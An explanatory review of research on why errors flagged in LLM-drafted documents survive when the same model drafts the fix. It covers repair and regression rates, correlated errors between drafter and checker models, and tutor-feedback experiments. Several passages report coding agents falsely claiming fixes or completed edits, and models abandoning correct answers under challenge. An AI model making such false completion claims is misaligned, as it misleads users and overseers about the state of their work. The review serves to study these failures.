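# Why Flagged Errors Persist When the Same AI Process Drafts the Fix

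## What it means for a flagged error to survive its fix

People who draft a document with a language model often use the same model to fix mistakes that someone finds in it. The mistake may remain, or a new one may replace it, and occasionally the model's reply describes a repair that was never made. Researchers have studied parts of this problem since the early 2020s, mostly under the name self-correction. The main questions are how often a known error survives an attempted fix, and how much of that is due to the same model having made the error rather than the error being hard for anyone to fix.

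Suppose an analyst in a city transport office asks a model to write a report on the bus service from a spreadsheet. The report says passenger numbers fell by 12% last year, but the figure in the spreadsheet is 2%. The wrong figure appears on page 3 and again in the summary. The introduction refers to a "sharp decline", and the last page recommends closing two routes because of it. A colleague reads the draft and writes back that the 12% looks wrong. That message is a flag, an explicit statement that a particular output is wrong. The analyst pastes it into the same chat and asks for a corrected version. That new version is the fix, even if it still contains the error.

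### Five steps, and five ways to fail

Correcting the report takes five steps. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, which the colleague has done. Somebody then has to locate the error, which may mean finding the misread column as well as the bad number, draft a fix, and check it against the spreadsheet. Finally, they have to update everything that relied on the old figure: the summary, the "sharp decline", and the two doomed routes. *What Else Needs Fixing?* (2026), a study of documents written in conversation with a model, calls this last step revision propagation.

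Some flags leave more of the correction to be done than others. "Something is off in the passenger section" tells the reader that there is an error and little else. "Page 3 should read 2%, see the totals column" also locates the error and provides nearly all of the fix, but somebody still has to check the fix and carry it over.

The steps should be kept apart because skill at one says little about skill at another. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave 500 school maths problems to three older models and collected their wrong solutions. Each model was then asked to judge whether its own solution was correct and, in a separate test, to check and repair it. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its errors and repaired 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% but repaired 29.1%. Presumably a model can repair an error it has not noticed by solving the problem again.

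The simplest way a fix can fail is that the error remains. The new draft still has the 12% figure, perhaps reworded as "roughly one passenger in eight". The fix can also replace the error with a new one, so that the fall is now given as 7%.

A third possibility is deletion. The sentence about passenger numbers disappears, so nothing in the report is false any more, but the report no longer shows the city how its buses are doing. Anyone who checks the fix by searching for "12%" will pass it. Designers of editing tests have to guard against this. Kruthof (2026) ran the scoring for *EditPropBench*, a test of how well models update scientific manuscripts, on a dummy editor that returns an empty document, to make sure it earned no credit.

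In the fourth outcome, the fix exists only in the covering message, which reads "I've corrected the figure to 2%" when the report still has 12%. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. A user reported that a program kept failing because database tables were missing. The coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) added some code and wrote that the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only after the user objected. The routine was discarding every database instruction because each one began with a comment. In a separate sample of 435 work reports from real sessions, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. That figure covers all kinds of work, so it is not the rate at which flagged errors are falsely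 reported as fixed, but it does make this outcome look ordinary. Anthropic and OpenAI also treat it as a known fault. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic's published safety documents score "false completion claims" and OpenAI's list "overclaiming success".

Last, the fix may reach only one place. Page 3 now has 2%, but the introduction still describes a sharp decline. One of Kruthof's test items changes the size of a dataset from 215 documents to 80. Models nearly always updated sentences that repeat the number, but did much worse with sentences that only depend on it, such as one describing the set-up as "spanning a few hundred items". The best of five editing systems, a version of Claude Opus, missed about 30% of these harder cases, even though the instruction included both the old and new values, which is about as much detail as a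 flag can give. Claude Opus had no part in writing the manuscripts, so this failure can occur even when the author and the fixer are different.

The outcomes can also occur together. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints, paraphrases one about an agent that failed to update one file in 15 but reported that it had.

### What "the same process" can mean

The analyst sent the bus report back to whatever had produced it. To see what that involves, it helps to know roughly how a language model writes. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and it chooses each token in the light of everything before it. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, give the standard formula, which written out runs:

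pθ(x) = pθ(x₁) × pθ(x₂ | x₁) × pθ(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

Here x is the text, x₁, x₂ and so on are its tokens, and the upright bar means "given". The probability of the whole text is the probability of the first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. θ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The context is everything to the right of the bar, including the instructions, the spreadsheet, the first draft and the colleague's objection.

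The colleague's objection does not change the model's parameters, θ. It only adds text to the end of the context, which still contains the first draft, including the 12% figure.

"The same process" might mean the same model, with the same parameters θ. It might also mean the same conversation, with the failed attempt still in the context, or the same human-AI workflow, including the analyst, the spreadsheet, the office template, the deadline, and the habit of pasting comments into a chat window and forwarding whatever comes out.

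The model, the context and the workflow can change separately. Opening a new chat with the same model clears the context but keeps the weights, while pasting the whole exchange into a rival company's model keeps the context but changes the weights. If the error comes from a mislabelled column, a different model in a new chat may well produce 12% again, because the workflow still supplies that column. A workflow can also carry a false repair from one conversation to the next. As Yang and colleagues point out, agents that resume a job in a fresh session depend on records of earlier work, and those records may include a claim that the bug is fixed.

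So a study of one kind of sameness does not settle the others. Suppose the model repeats its 12% in the original chat. Its weights may dispose it to misread that column, seeing its earlier answer may lead it to repeat it, or the spreadsheet may be at fault. An experiment that changes only the model tests only the first explanation. Some evidence points to a bias in the model itself. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, published in Communications of the ACM, Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona describes tests of six models on translation, text generation and maths. All six rated their own output too favourably, and the bias grew with each round of self-correction, though larger models showed less of it. But those models were revising in response to their own feedback, not a colleague's objection.

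### Correction without help

Research on self-correction distinguishes cases by where the feedback comes from. In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its answer without outside information about whether it is wrong. A prompt like "check your work" or "are you sure?" still counts as intrinsic, because the user would type the same words if the answer were right. External feedback is information from outside the model's judgement, such as a failed test, a reference answer, or comments from a colleague who has looked at the spreadsheet.

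*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined earlier reports of large gains from asking models to review their answers. Some of those experiments used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a right answer never went back for revision. The paper tested models with and without this stopping rule. On a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 began at 95.5% correct and rose to 97.5% with the rule. Without it, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. All four models tested without the rule lost accuracy on the maths problems and on a set of common-sense questions. The paper's explanation was that a model cannot properly judge its own reasoning, and that the request to review adds text to the context, which can lead the model away from an answer that was already its best.

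Some of what looks like correction is only the benefit of having more tries. In the same study, answers to the maths problems improved when several copies of one model debated them, but a majority vote over independent attempts did better. With nine responses each, the vote scored 88.2% and the debate 83.0%.

The stopping rule effectively served as an accurate flag, because the model had to revise only when it was wrong. GPT-4 answered 200 of the maths problems, and its accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, so five of its nine errors survived up to two rounds of revision. On 100 harder questions that required combining several facts, 51 answers were wrong at the start and 41 at the end. Most of the flagged errors therefore survived in both sets, though the samples are tiny and the model got no hint about where it had gone wrong.

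A month later Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and correcting errors separately. They collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first wrong step in each. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly on where it was. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, located it correctly 52.87% of the time. Since GPT-4 had not written the solutions, its difficulty was with finding errors in general, not just its own. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports similar trouble with students' solutions, even when the model is given the correct solution.

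For the second half, Tyen and colleagues supplied the location of each error. They cut each solution off just before the wrong step and had PaLM 2 rewrite that step, with more randomness, and finish the solution. Depending on the puzzle, this repaired 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, compared with 5% to 22% when the cut came at a random place. The "can correct" in the paper's title refers to these repairs, but it is generous, since 56% to 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Samanta and colleagues add that even the successes are perhaps unsurprising, because restarting from a correct beginning takes no more skill than solving the original problem.

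When the model rewrote a wrong step, it often produced the same step again, so Tyen and colleagues allowed up to eight attempts to get a different one. The model cannot have been copying the wrong step, because that step was no longer in the context. Given the same question and the same opening steps, the same weights tended to produce the same mistake.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction up to May 2024. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks using its own prompted feedback. Many reported successes had relied on the correct answers or had started from a needlessly weak prompt, which left a lot to improve. Self-correction did work with reliable external feedback, such as the result of running a program, and after large-scale training for the purpose. It also worked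 on tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing names that a model can verify one by one. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing the feedback, not acting on it.

Revision can also make correct answers wrong. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* (ACL 2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave a range of models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and then asked, "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-4o overturned 11.3% of its correct answers, OpenAI's o1-preview 13.2%, DeepSeek R1 7.9% and the small Llama-3.1-8B 58.8%. This share is the regression rate; the repair rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects. Inside another small Llama model, "Are you sure?" shifted the leaning between yes and no in much the same way as "You are wrong." Repeating the question after the challenge cut GPT-4o's regression rate to 6.0%, and training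 on ten examples cut it to zero. Ten examples cannot have taught the model many facts, so the problem seems to be a habit of changing answers when challenged. If that is right, a changed figure in the bus report is weak evidence that the model has identified what was wrong with the old one.

The "yet" in Huang and colleagues' title left room for later models to correct themselves, and some now do. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that unaided revision helped on average on every benchmark. It helped most on logic puzzles whose answers are easy to check, where it removed about two thirds of the errors. But when Zhang (2026) ran a similar test on openly available models in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on yes-or-no questions and in 10 of 28 on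 school maths.

In most of this work, the model is not told whether its answer is wrong, and the usual diagnosis is that finding the error is the hard part. In the analyst's case, somebody has already found and flagged the error, so the fix should be easy if that diagnosis is complete. The nine maths errors and the cut-off solutions suggest it is not, though they come from models more than three years old that were not told why they were wrong. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) also suggests this, since a model corrected 16.9% of its answers when told only that they were wrong, and 19.9% when a detector had also marked the suspect passages. Separate experiments, such as *Feedback Friction*, are needed to show what happens when the flag is accurate and properly explained.

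## How repair, damage and hard cases add up over repeated rounds

When a fix fails, sending the draft back gives the model another chance to repair the error, but also another chance to spoil something that was right. The errors that survive the early rounds may be ones the model was never likely to repair. A little algebra shows how much each effect matters.

### Two rates and a limit

Suppose a model has answered a large set of questions and got a share a of them right. It then revises every answer, with repair rate r and regression rate g. The accuracy after the round is

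a(1 − g) + (1 − a)r

The first term covers the right answers that stay right, and the second covers the repairs. If a = 0.80, r = 0.30 and g = 0.05, a round repairs six of every 100 answers and spoils four, so accuracy rises to 0.82. If g is 0.10 instead, the round still repairs six but spoils eight, and accuracy falls to 0.78.

A round therefore helps only if (1 − a)r is larger than ag, or equivalently if

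r/g > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is 3 when accuracy is 75%, 4 when it is 80% and 19 when it is 95%, so revising a good draft is riskier than revising a poor one. If the bus report contains 40 figures and only the 12% figure is wrong, the right-hand side is 39. Suppose the model rewrites the whole report in response to the flag and has a 90% chance of repairing that figure. The new report will on average contain more errors than the old one if the model has more than about a 2.3% chance of spoiling each of the other figures.

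If r and g stay the same from round to round, accuracy moves towards r/(r + g), wherever it started. In the example, the limit is about 0.86 with the lower regression rate and 0.75 with the higher one. The distance to the limit is multiplied by 1 − r − g each round. Answers keep changing even when accuracy has levelled off at the limit. With g = 0.05, each round still repairs about four answers in 100 and spoils another four.

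Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight models and eight datasets in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They estimated the two rates from a single round and used them to predict the results of five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measurements. But their models saw only the latest answer in each round, whereas in a chat the earlier attempts stay in view and may affect later ones. The rates may also change between rounds for other reasons. Samanta and colleagues found that models became worse at recognising right answers the longer those answers stayed in a correction loop, which would tend to increase g.

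### Measured rates

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, use the same two rates and reach the same break-even rule. They tested seven models on two sets of maths problems and one of general reasoning questions. Only models with a regression rate below about 0.5% maintained or improved their accuracy after revision. o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini broke even, while GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy.

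The 0.5% boundary is specific to these models and questions, because the boundary depends on a and r. With a = 0.80 and r = 0.30, for example, revision raises accuracy as long as g is below 7.5%. A boundary as low as 0.5% suggests that the models repaired few of their errors or had few errors to repair.

Liu and Meng also changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer first. This cut GPT-4o-mini's regression rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. A 2% regression rate can lower the score by at most two points a round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. Without that damage, any repairs should have raised the score. It rose by only 0.2 points, so either the model was repairing hardly anything or the new prompt suppressed repairs as well. Liu and Meng think that prompting can prevent damage but that raising the repair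 rate probably takes training.

Many studies report only the accuracy before and after revision, which isn't enough to determine the rates of repair and damage. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026), which derives the break-even rule independently, revisits the GPT-4 result of Huang and colleagues, in which one round of review lowered the score from 191 out of 200 to 183. To lose eight answers overall, GPT-4 could have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17.

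Reitich's own experiments, which used small open models, counted repairs and damage separately. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included material written by a second model, Mistral, it broke 100. In another experiment, each model solved 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing the other's worked solutions. Llama repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. Mistral, much the weaker of the two at this task, repaired 263 of 327 and spoiled only 10 of 173. So a second model's contribution can do more harm than good, and r and g depend on the combination of models, prompts and tasks rather than on one model alone.

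Low repair rates also occur when the model has help. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), unaided reflection lowered one model's accuracy from 75.0% to 74.1%. Revision guided by an oracle, a source that has the correct answers, raised accuracy to 77.6%, but the model still repaired only 17.1% of its wrong answers.

### Why repair levels off

If accurate flags let the model revise only wrong answers, g is zero and the limit r/(r + g) is 1, so the model should eventually fix every error. Yang and colleagues predict this from their scaling theory, and when they protected right answers with an oracle, accuracy did climb to 100%. But in other work, models given accurate feedback have stopped improving while many errors remained.

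One explanation is that r is an average over errors with very different chances of repair. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. In the first case, every error has a 42.5% chance of repair in each round. In the second, half the errors have an 80% chance and half have a 5% chance, which also averages 42.5%.

| Round | Errors left, equal chances | Errors left, unequal chances | Repair rate that round, unequal chances |
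|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 42.5% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| 3 | 19.0% | 43.3% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 10.9% | 40.8% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 38.7% | 5.1% |

The two cases look identical after one round, but after five, about 6% of the errors remain in the first and about 39% in the second. The repair rate falls in the second case because the easy errors have been fixed and mostly hard ones remain, not because any individual error has become harder to repair. There is still no ceiling, since even errors with a 5% chance of repair per round would eventually be fixed, but getting below 4% would take about 50 rounds, which is more than anyone would request for a bus report.

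Hard cases are only one possible cause of a curve that flattens in this way. The same curve would appear if all the errors began equally easy and each failed attempt left in the context made the next attempt less likely to succeed. One could test between these explanations by giving the errors that remain after several rounds to the same model in a fresh session. If they are simply hard for that model, it should do no better there.

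### Two tests of the hard-case explanation

Li found that a stronger model repaired a smaller share of its own errors than a weaker one when asked to check its work. DeepSeek's chat model solved 94% of the 500 maths problems and repaired five of its 30 errors (16.7%), while GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and repaired 45 of its 168 errors (26.8%). Li's "error depth hypothesis" is that stronger models have already eliminated the shallow slips, so their remaining errors are deeper, such as misreading the problem.

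Five out of 30 is weak evidence, since DeepSeek's 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35% and contains all of GPT-3.5's, which runs from 20% to 34%. The evidence on error types is also weak, because each model classified its own mistakes, and a model that has misread a problem can't reliably identify the misreading.

If every error had kept its first-round chance of repair, three rounds would have removed 61% of GPT-3.5's errors, 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's and 42% of DeepSeek's. Li measured 68%, 61% and 20%. The two weaker models came close to these predictions, but DeepSeek stopped making progress almost at once, as would be expected if most of its errors were hard for it to repair. The comparison is rough because the repeated rounds used a somewhat different procedure from the single check, and DeepSeek's shortfall is only the difference between six repairs and an expected 12 or 13.

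Li also gave the models hints about where the error was, which each model had written for itself. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Haiku's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes that the hints hurt all the models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight. A model that cannot find its error will direct itself to the wrong step, so these results are weak evidence about hints from someone who has found the right step. When Tyen and colleagues supplied the true locations, repairs went up.

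The larger limitation is that each model tried to repair only its own errors. DeepSeek may have repaired fewer because its errors were harder or because it is worse at repair, and Li's design cannot separate the two. Having each model repair the other's errors would help. If GPT-3.5 also failed on DeepSeek's 30 problems while DeepSeek easily repaired GPT-3.5's 168, the difficulty of the errors would explain the difference.

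In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) asked whether knowing the type of mistake makes it easier to repair. Hegde tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023 that solved 27.8% of the school maths problems in the test set. On 1,068 problems the model had failed, a plain retry succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.5% for a retry informed by a diagnosis of the failure, such as a wrong plan or a misread question. The improvement is unlikely to be chance, but more than four fifths of the failures remained even with the diagnosis.

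Hegde's explanation is that most of the failed solutions contained nothing a repair could build on. In 67% of them, every equation the model wrote was true, but the answer was still wrong. One problem concerns a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model's arithmetic was correct but its plan was wrong, because it multiplied the 16 eggs by the three she eats. It arrived at $82 instead of $18. Hegde estimates that at most about 16% of the failures began with correct steps that a repair could keep. Repairing the others meant solving from scratch a problem the model had just failed to solve.

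The study also measures the harm from false flags. A program flagged 540 answers in the test set as suspect, and 473 of them were wrong. Retrying repaired 58 of those but spoiled 50 of the 67 flagged answers that were right, a net gain of eight on a test of 1,319 questions. The break-even rule applies here too, with a now standing for the share of flagged answers that were already right. At these rates, at least 85.9% of the flags must be accurate for retrying to help, and 87.6% were. Hegde estimates that perfect flags, with the same number of retries, would have gained only about 66 questions. Doubling the repair rate would have gained as much.

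This is good evidence that detection was not the main obstacle for one weak model, but weaker evidence about flags that come with an explanation. According to Hegde, the diagnosis guided the choice of worked examples in the prompt, which is much less help than a person explaining what went wrong. No other model attempted the problems LLaMA-2 failed, but GPT-4 solved nearly all of a sample from the same collection in Huang and colleagues' study, so most of those problems were probably not hard for stronger models.

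### When the checker shares the drafter's weakness

A different model should be able to fix an error that is hard only for the model that made it. If the error is hard for models generally, switching models will not help, and a second model checking the fix may also miss the problem. Suppose 20% of a model's fixes are wrong. If a checker misses 10% of the wrong fixes, then 2% of all fixes are wrong and undetected. If the checker shares the drafter's weaknesses and misses 60% of them, that figure rises to 12%. These numbers are again illustrative, but the second checker could score as well as the first when tested on errors from a different drafter.

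Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Let two models judge the same false claims, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that each wrongly accepts. The share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the two models jointly accept 0.5% of the false claims if their errors are independent, and 5% if the better model's errors are all shared by the other.

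They measured these quantities in 15 open models, mostly using probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. With one kind of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. This is only a weak reason to use a checker from another company, because joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second kind of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula shows why the benefit is so small. Two models that are each wrong 20% of the time would jointly accept 4% of false claims if their errors were independent, 8.2% with a correlation of 0.26 and 9.8% with 0.36. Most of the increase is already present at 0.26, and a slightly less accurate checker can cancel the remaining difference. On average, disagreement between two probes exposed only about 40%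 of the better one's errors. The checker that misses 60% is therefore plausible, though accepting a false claim is simpler than approving a bad fix.

When models are wrong, they also tend to make the same mistake. On a set of exam questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that related models agree more on wrong answers, as do more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models'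 mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If this trend holds, a second opinion from another leading model is less useful than it used to be.

Some errors don't recur even when the same model repeats the task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 steps of a long puzzle, and no step was wrong in both runs. These errors look like random slips, which almost any second attempt will catch. An exam question with one tempting wrong option is more likely to produce the same error twice. A real document presumably contains both kinds of error, like the mixture in the table.

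The studies so far mostly compare models that judge the same material independently. In practice, the checker reads what the drafter wrote and may find it persuasive. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured how much more accurate a model's solutions are when one keeps only those the checker accepts. Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from a checker from a different model family. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong solutions when these came from themselves or a closely related model. Across families, the more a checker's own solutions resembled the drafter's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

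This advantage for outside checkers is larger than the one Gorbett and colleagues found, possibly because their models judged short claims that neither had written, so neither could be misled by its own reasoning. But some of the advantage would appear even if models had no bias toward their own reasoning. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, two of the stronger families in the study, already checked themselves while solving in 96% and 73% of their answers, so the same model had often already missed the errors that remained. A strong model would also miss more of its own errors even if it didn't know who had written them, because its own errors come from questions it cannot do, while many of the errors it sees from other models come from questions it finds easy. A cleaner test would give the same wrong solution to two equally able checkers, only one of which had written it.

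## Experiments that give the model accurate feedback

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models correct their errors when a tutor explains them. The tutor was a second model that could see the correct answer, and the first model had up to ten attempts at each question. The tutor's advice led to many corrections, but some errors remained after all ten attempts.

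### Ten attempts with a tutor

The model under test, or solver, answers a question, and a program compares its answer with the reference answer. If they differ, the tutor reads the question, the reference answer and every earlier attempt, and writes advice on where the solver went wrong. The solver then gets the question again, with all its past attempts and the advice on each. Correct answers are not revised, so accuracy cannot fall.

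Jiang and colleagues compared three levels of feedback. At the simplest level, the solver received only a flag that its answer was incorrect and a request to try again. At the middle level, the solver wrote itself advice with the reference answer in view, then tried again with only the advice. At the top level, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini wrote the advice.

A tutor that knows the answer can give it away. The instructions forbade this, and a filter replaced any final answer the tutor still gave with "[masked]". The filter masked the letter of the right option in multiple-choice questions and every accepted form of the answer in trivia questions. A colleague reading the bus report under these rules could write "you have read the wrong column on page 3" but not "it should be 2%".

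The nine tasks were two sets of competition maths problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two of trivia, two of multiple-choice exam questions, one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and two of long multiplication, one of them in base 16. The solvers were three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ran both with and without extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons at length before answering.

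Good advice helped much more than a bare flag. Llama 4 Maverick ended with 14 of the 30 AIME problems right when given bare flags and 22 when given the best advice. Its GPQA score rose from 85.9% to 96.5%. The smaller Llama 4 Scout gained 33.3 percentage points on AIME and 13.1 on GPQA from the better feedback, and the older Llama 3.3 gained 26.7 and 6.6.

Models usually improved quickly for two to four rounds and then slowly, as they would if some errors were more likely to be fixed than others. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 points below the study's target on AIME (roughly five to seven problems) and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA (roughly 6 to 16 of the 198 questions).

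The GPQA shortfall is small, but solvers could have avoided it without understanding any of the advice. Each question has four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would have every question right by its fourth attempt. With bare flags, Maverick still had 28 questions (14%) wrong after ten attempts. Someone who picked at random ten times, ignoring earlier picks, would miss only about 6%. A few of the 28 may be answers in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. But Jiang and colleagues also saw solvers return to the same one or two options round after round, even though the feedback had ruled them out.

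Bare flags can have the opposite effect too. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model trained on chemical reactions was told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. It seems to have treated the flag as an instruction to change the answer. Changing a wrong answer rarely helps when there are many possible answers, because most of the alternatives are also wrong.

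### How much of the failure was resistance?

Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the surviving errors to "feedback resistance", their term for a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. They had OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges behind errors that the two Claude solvers never fixed, and sort the errors by cause. Resistance accounted for between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the task and the solver. Most of the others were attributed to feedback that was wrong, ambiguous or irrelevant.

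The target accuracy appears to come from the same sorting. The paper defines it as the accuracy of an ideal solver that uses all the feedback it gets. It gives no formula, but it refers readers to the sorting for details and notes that poor feedback lowers the target. Suppose a solver ends up with 80 of 100 questions right, and o4-mini attributes 15 of the remaining errors to resistance and five to bad feedback. An ideal solver would have fixed the 15, so the target is 95% and the shortfall is 15 points. If the target is calculated this way, the shortfall is just the share of all questions with surviving errors that o4-mini attributed to resistance, so it is not separate evidence of resistance.

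So a lot depends on the labels. Two people checked 50 errors from each task, and o4-mini's labels matched theirs 96% of the time, which is good evidence that it applied the categories as a person would. The categories are more doubtful. o4-mini's instructions listed six causes, including "not following feedback" and "too complicated", which meant that the problem was beyond the solver's knowledge. The published results have only three categories, and it is unclear which one includes "too complicated". On AIME, every surviving error is classed as resistance. Either o4-mini never labeled any of these errors "too complicated", or some that it did are counted as resistance.

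A solver can give a wrong answer after clear advice either because it ignored the advice or because it could not carry it out. In base 16 multiplication, the filter hid only the final sum and left the intermediate products visible, yet no solver got above 20% after ten rounds. In ordinary base 10 arithmetic, where the filter hid more, both Claude models became nearly perfect. They more likely failed in base 16 because they could not do the remaining arithmetic reliably than because they resisted feedback, since they had used feedback well in base 10. However, Jiang and colleagues add that the tutor's grasp of base 16 was also imperfect.

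Some of the percentages are also based on few errors. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on GPQA, the split is 85.7% resistance and 14.3% bad feedback, which would result from dividing seven errors six to one. And o4-mini saw only the first five rounds of each exchange, so it could not have considered any better feedback in later rounds.

Masking makes some of the advice too vague to call "clear and accurate". In one of the paper's examples of resistance, Scout is asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution, and answers wheat. The tutor replies at some length that the solver should look for the cereal that came first, but gives no fact that favours rice, barley or millet. Scout answers wheat again. Accounts of the Green Revolution often begin with Norman Borlaug's high-yielding wheat, so the answer key, rather than Scout, may be wrong.

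A geometry problem gives better evidence of resistance to feedback. Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It assumed that the points nearer the centre form a smaller rectangle with sides half as long, and answered 1/4. The tutor explained that the boundaries are the perpendicular bisectors of the lines from the centre to the corners, and that these generally run at an angle. Each bisector cuts its quarter of the rectangle in half, so the answer is 1/2. When asked whether its understanding had changed, Scout said yes and accurately restated the point about the bisectors, but then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

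Scout's "yes" was typical. Solvers claimed to understand the feedback more than 95% of the time and said they would update their view more than 96% of the time. These replies are weak evidence of what happened inside the model, since a model can restate a correction without being able to use it in a solution. If the analyst asks the model whether it has understood the comment about the 12% figure, it will almost certainly say yes, so the analyst can't use that answer to judge whether the next draft will fix the error.

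### Does confidence explain it?

Models may resist feedback when they are confident in their answers. In their preprint's abstract, Jiang and colleagues rule out overconfidence, among other causes, but in the abstract published in the NeurIPS proceedings, they report that confidence does predict resistance. The full text contains an analysis for each conclusion, and the two analyses measure confidence differently.

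One measure uses the probabilities that the solver gave to the tokens of its original answer:

confidence = exp[(1/T) × Σ log p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, q)]

Here q is the question, aₜ is the t-th token of the answer and T is the number of tokens. This confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It was a good predictor of whether the original answer was right but a poor predictor of how much feedback would help. On GPQA the gains were largest at moderate confidence, and on trivia they varied without any pattern.

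In a long answer, the average token probability barely reflects uncertainty about a single token, even if that token decides the result. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens, and the deciding token has a probability of 0.5 while the other 299 each have a probability of 0.99. The average is 0.988, compared with 0.990 if the deciding token also had a probability of 0.99.

The other measure, semantic entropy, ignores wording and looks at whether the solver keeps reaching the same answer. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses from the solver with some randomness, grouped them by final answer, estimated the probability P(C) of each group C, and calculated

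H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

The entropy H is zero if all 50 responses agree, about 0.69 if two answers are equally likely, and higher if the responses scatter further. The share of initial errors that the solver eventually repaired rose from almost none at low entropy to between 40% and 80% at high entropy. This is the result in the proceedings abstract.

Low entropy does go with resistance, but it is a weak explanation for it, because the solver produced the 50 responses after reading the feedback, with its previous answer in view. If it gives the same wrong answer all 50 times, it will almost certainly give it on the next attempt too, so low entropy here is almost the same thing as resistance. A better test of whether confidence causes resistance would be to measure the entropy before any feedback arrives and see whether it still predicts what happens afterwards. Jiang and colleagues say they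 have no definitive explanation of the mechanism.

### Hard for one model, or hard for all?

Two other possible causes, the fame of a subject and the length of a calculation, did not explain why the models resisted feedback. Llama 3.3 was no more resistant on famous people and places than on obscure ones, as measured by Wikipedia page views. Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit, though it began with only ten of 450 five-digit problems and four of 450 six-digit problems right.

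Jiang and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times to find out how often it could get it right without help. They found no consistent relationship across tasks between this success rate and how much feedback helped. But in their data, the large majority of errors left after feedback were on questions the model could rarely answer without help. In one of the trivia sets, 122 of about 800 questions fell in the bottom group, which Llama 3.3 had answered correctly less than 10% of the time. After feedback it got 92 of the 122 right, even though the tutor could not name the answer. The other 30 made up most of the 35 errors left in the whole set. In ordinary five-digit multiplication, 97 of the 108 remaining errors were in the bottom group.

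So feedback repaired most of what this model could not do alone, and what it didn't repair was mostly already hard for the model. This fits the hard-case explanation and may be compatible with the result on entropy. A model can be wrong 100 times out of 100 because it has a firm misconception or because it is guessing among many possibilities, and a hint should help more when it is guessing.

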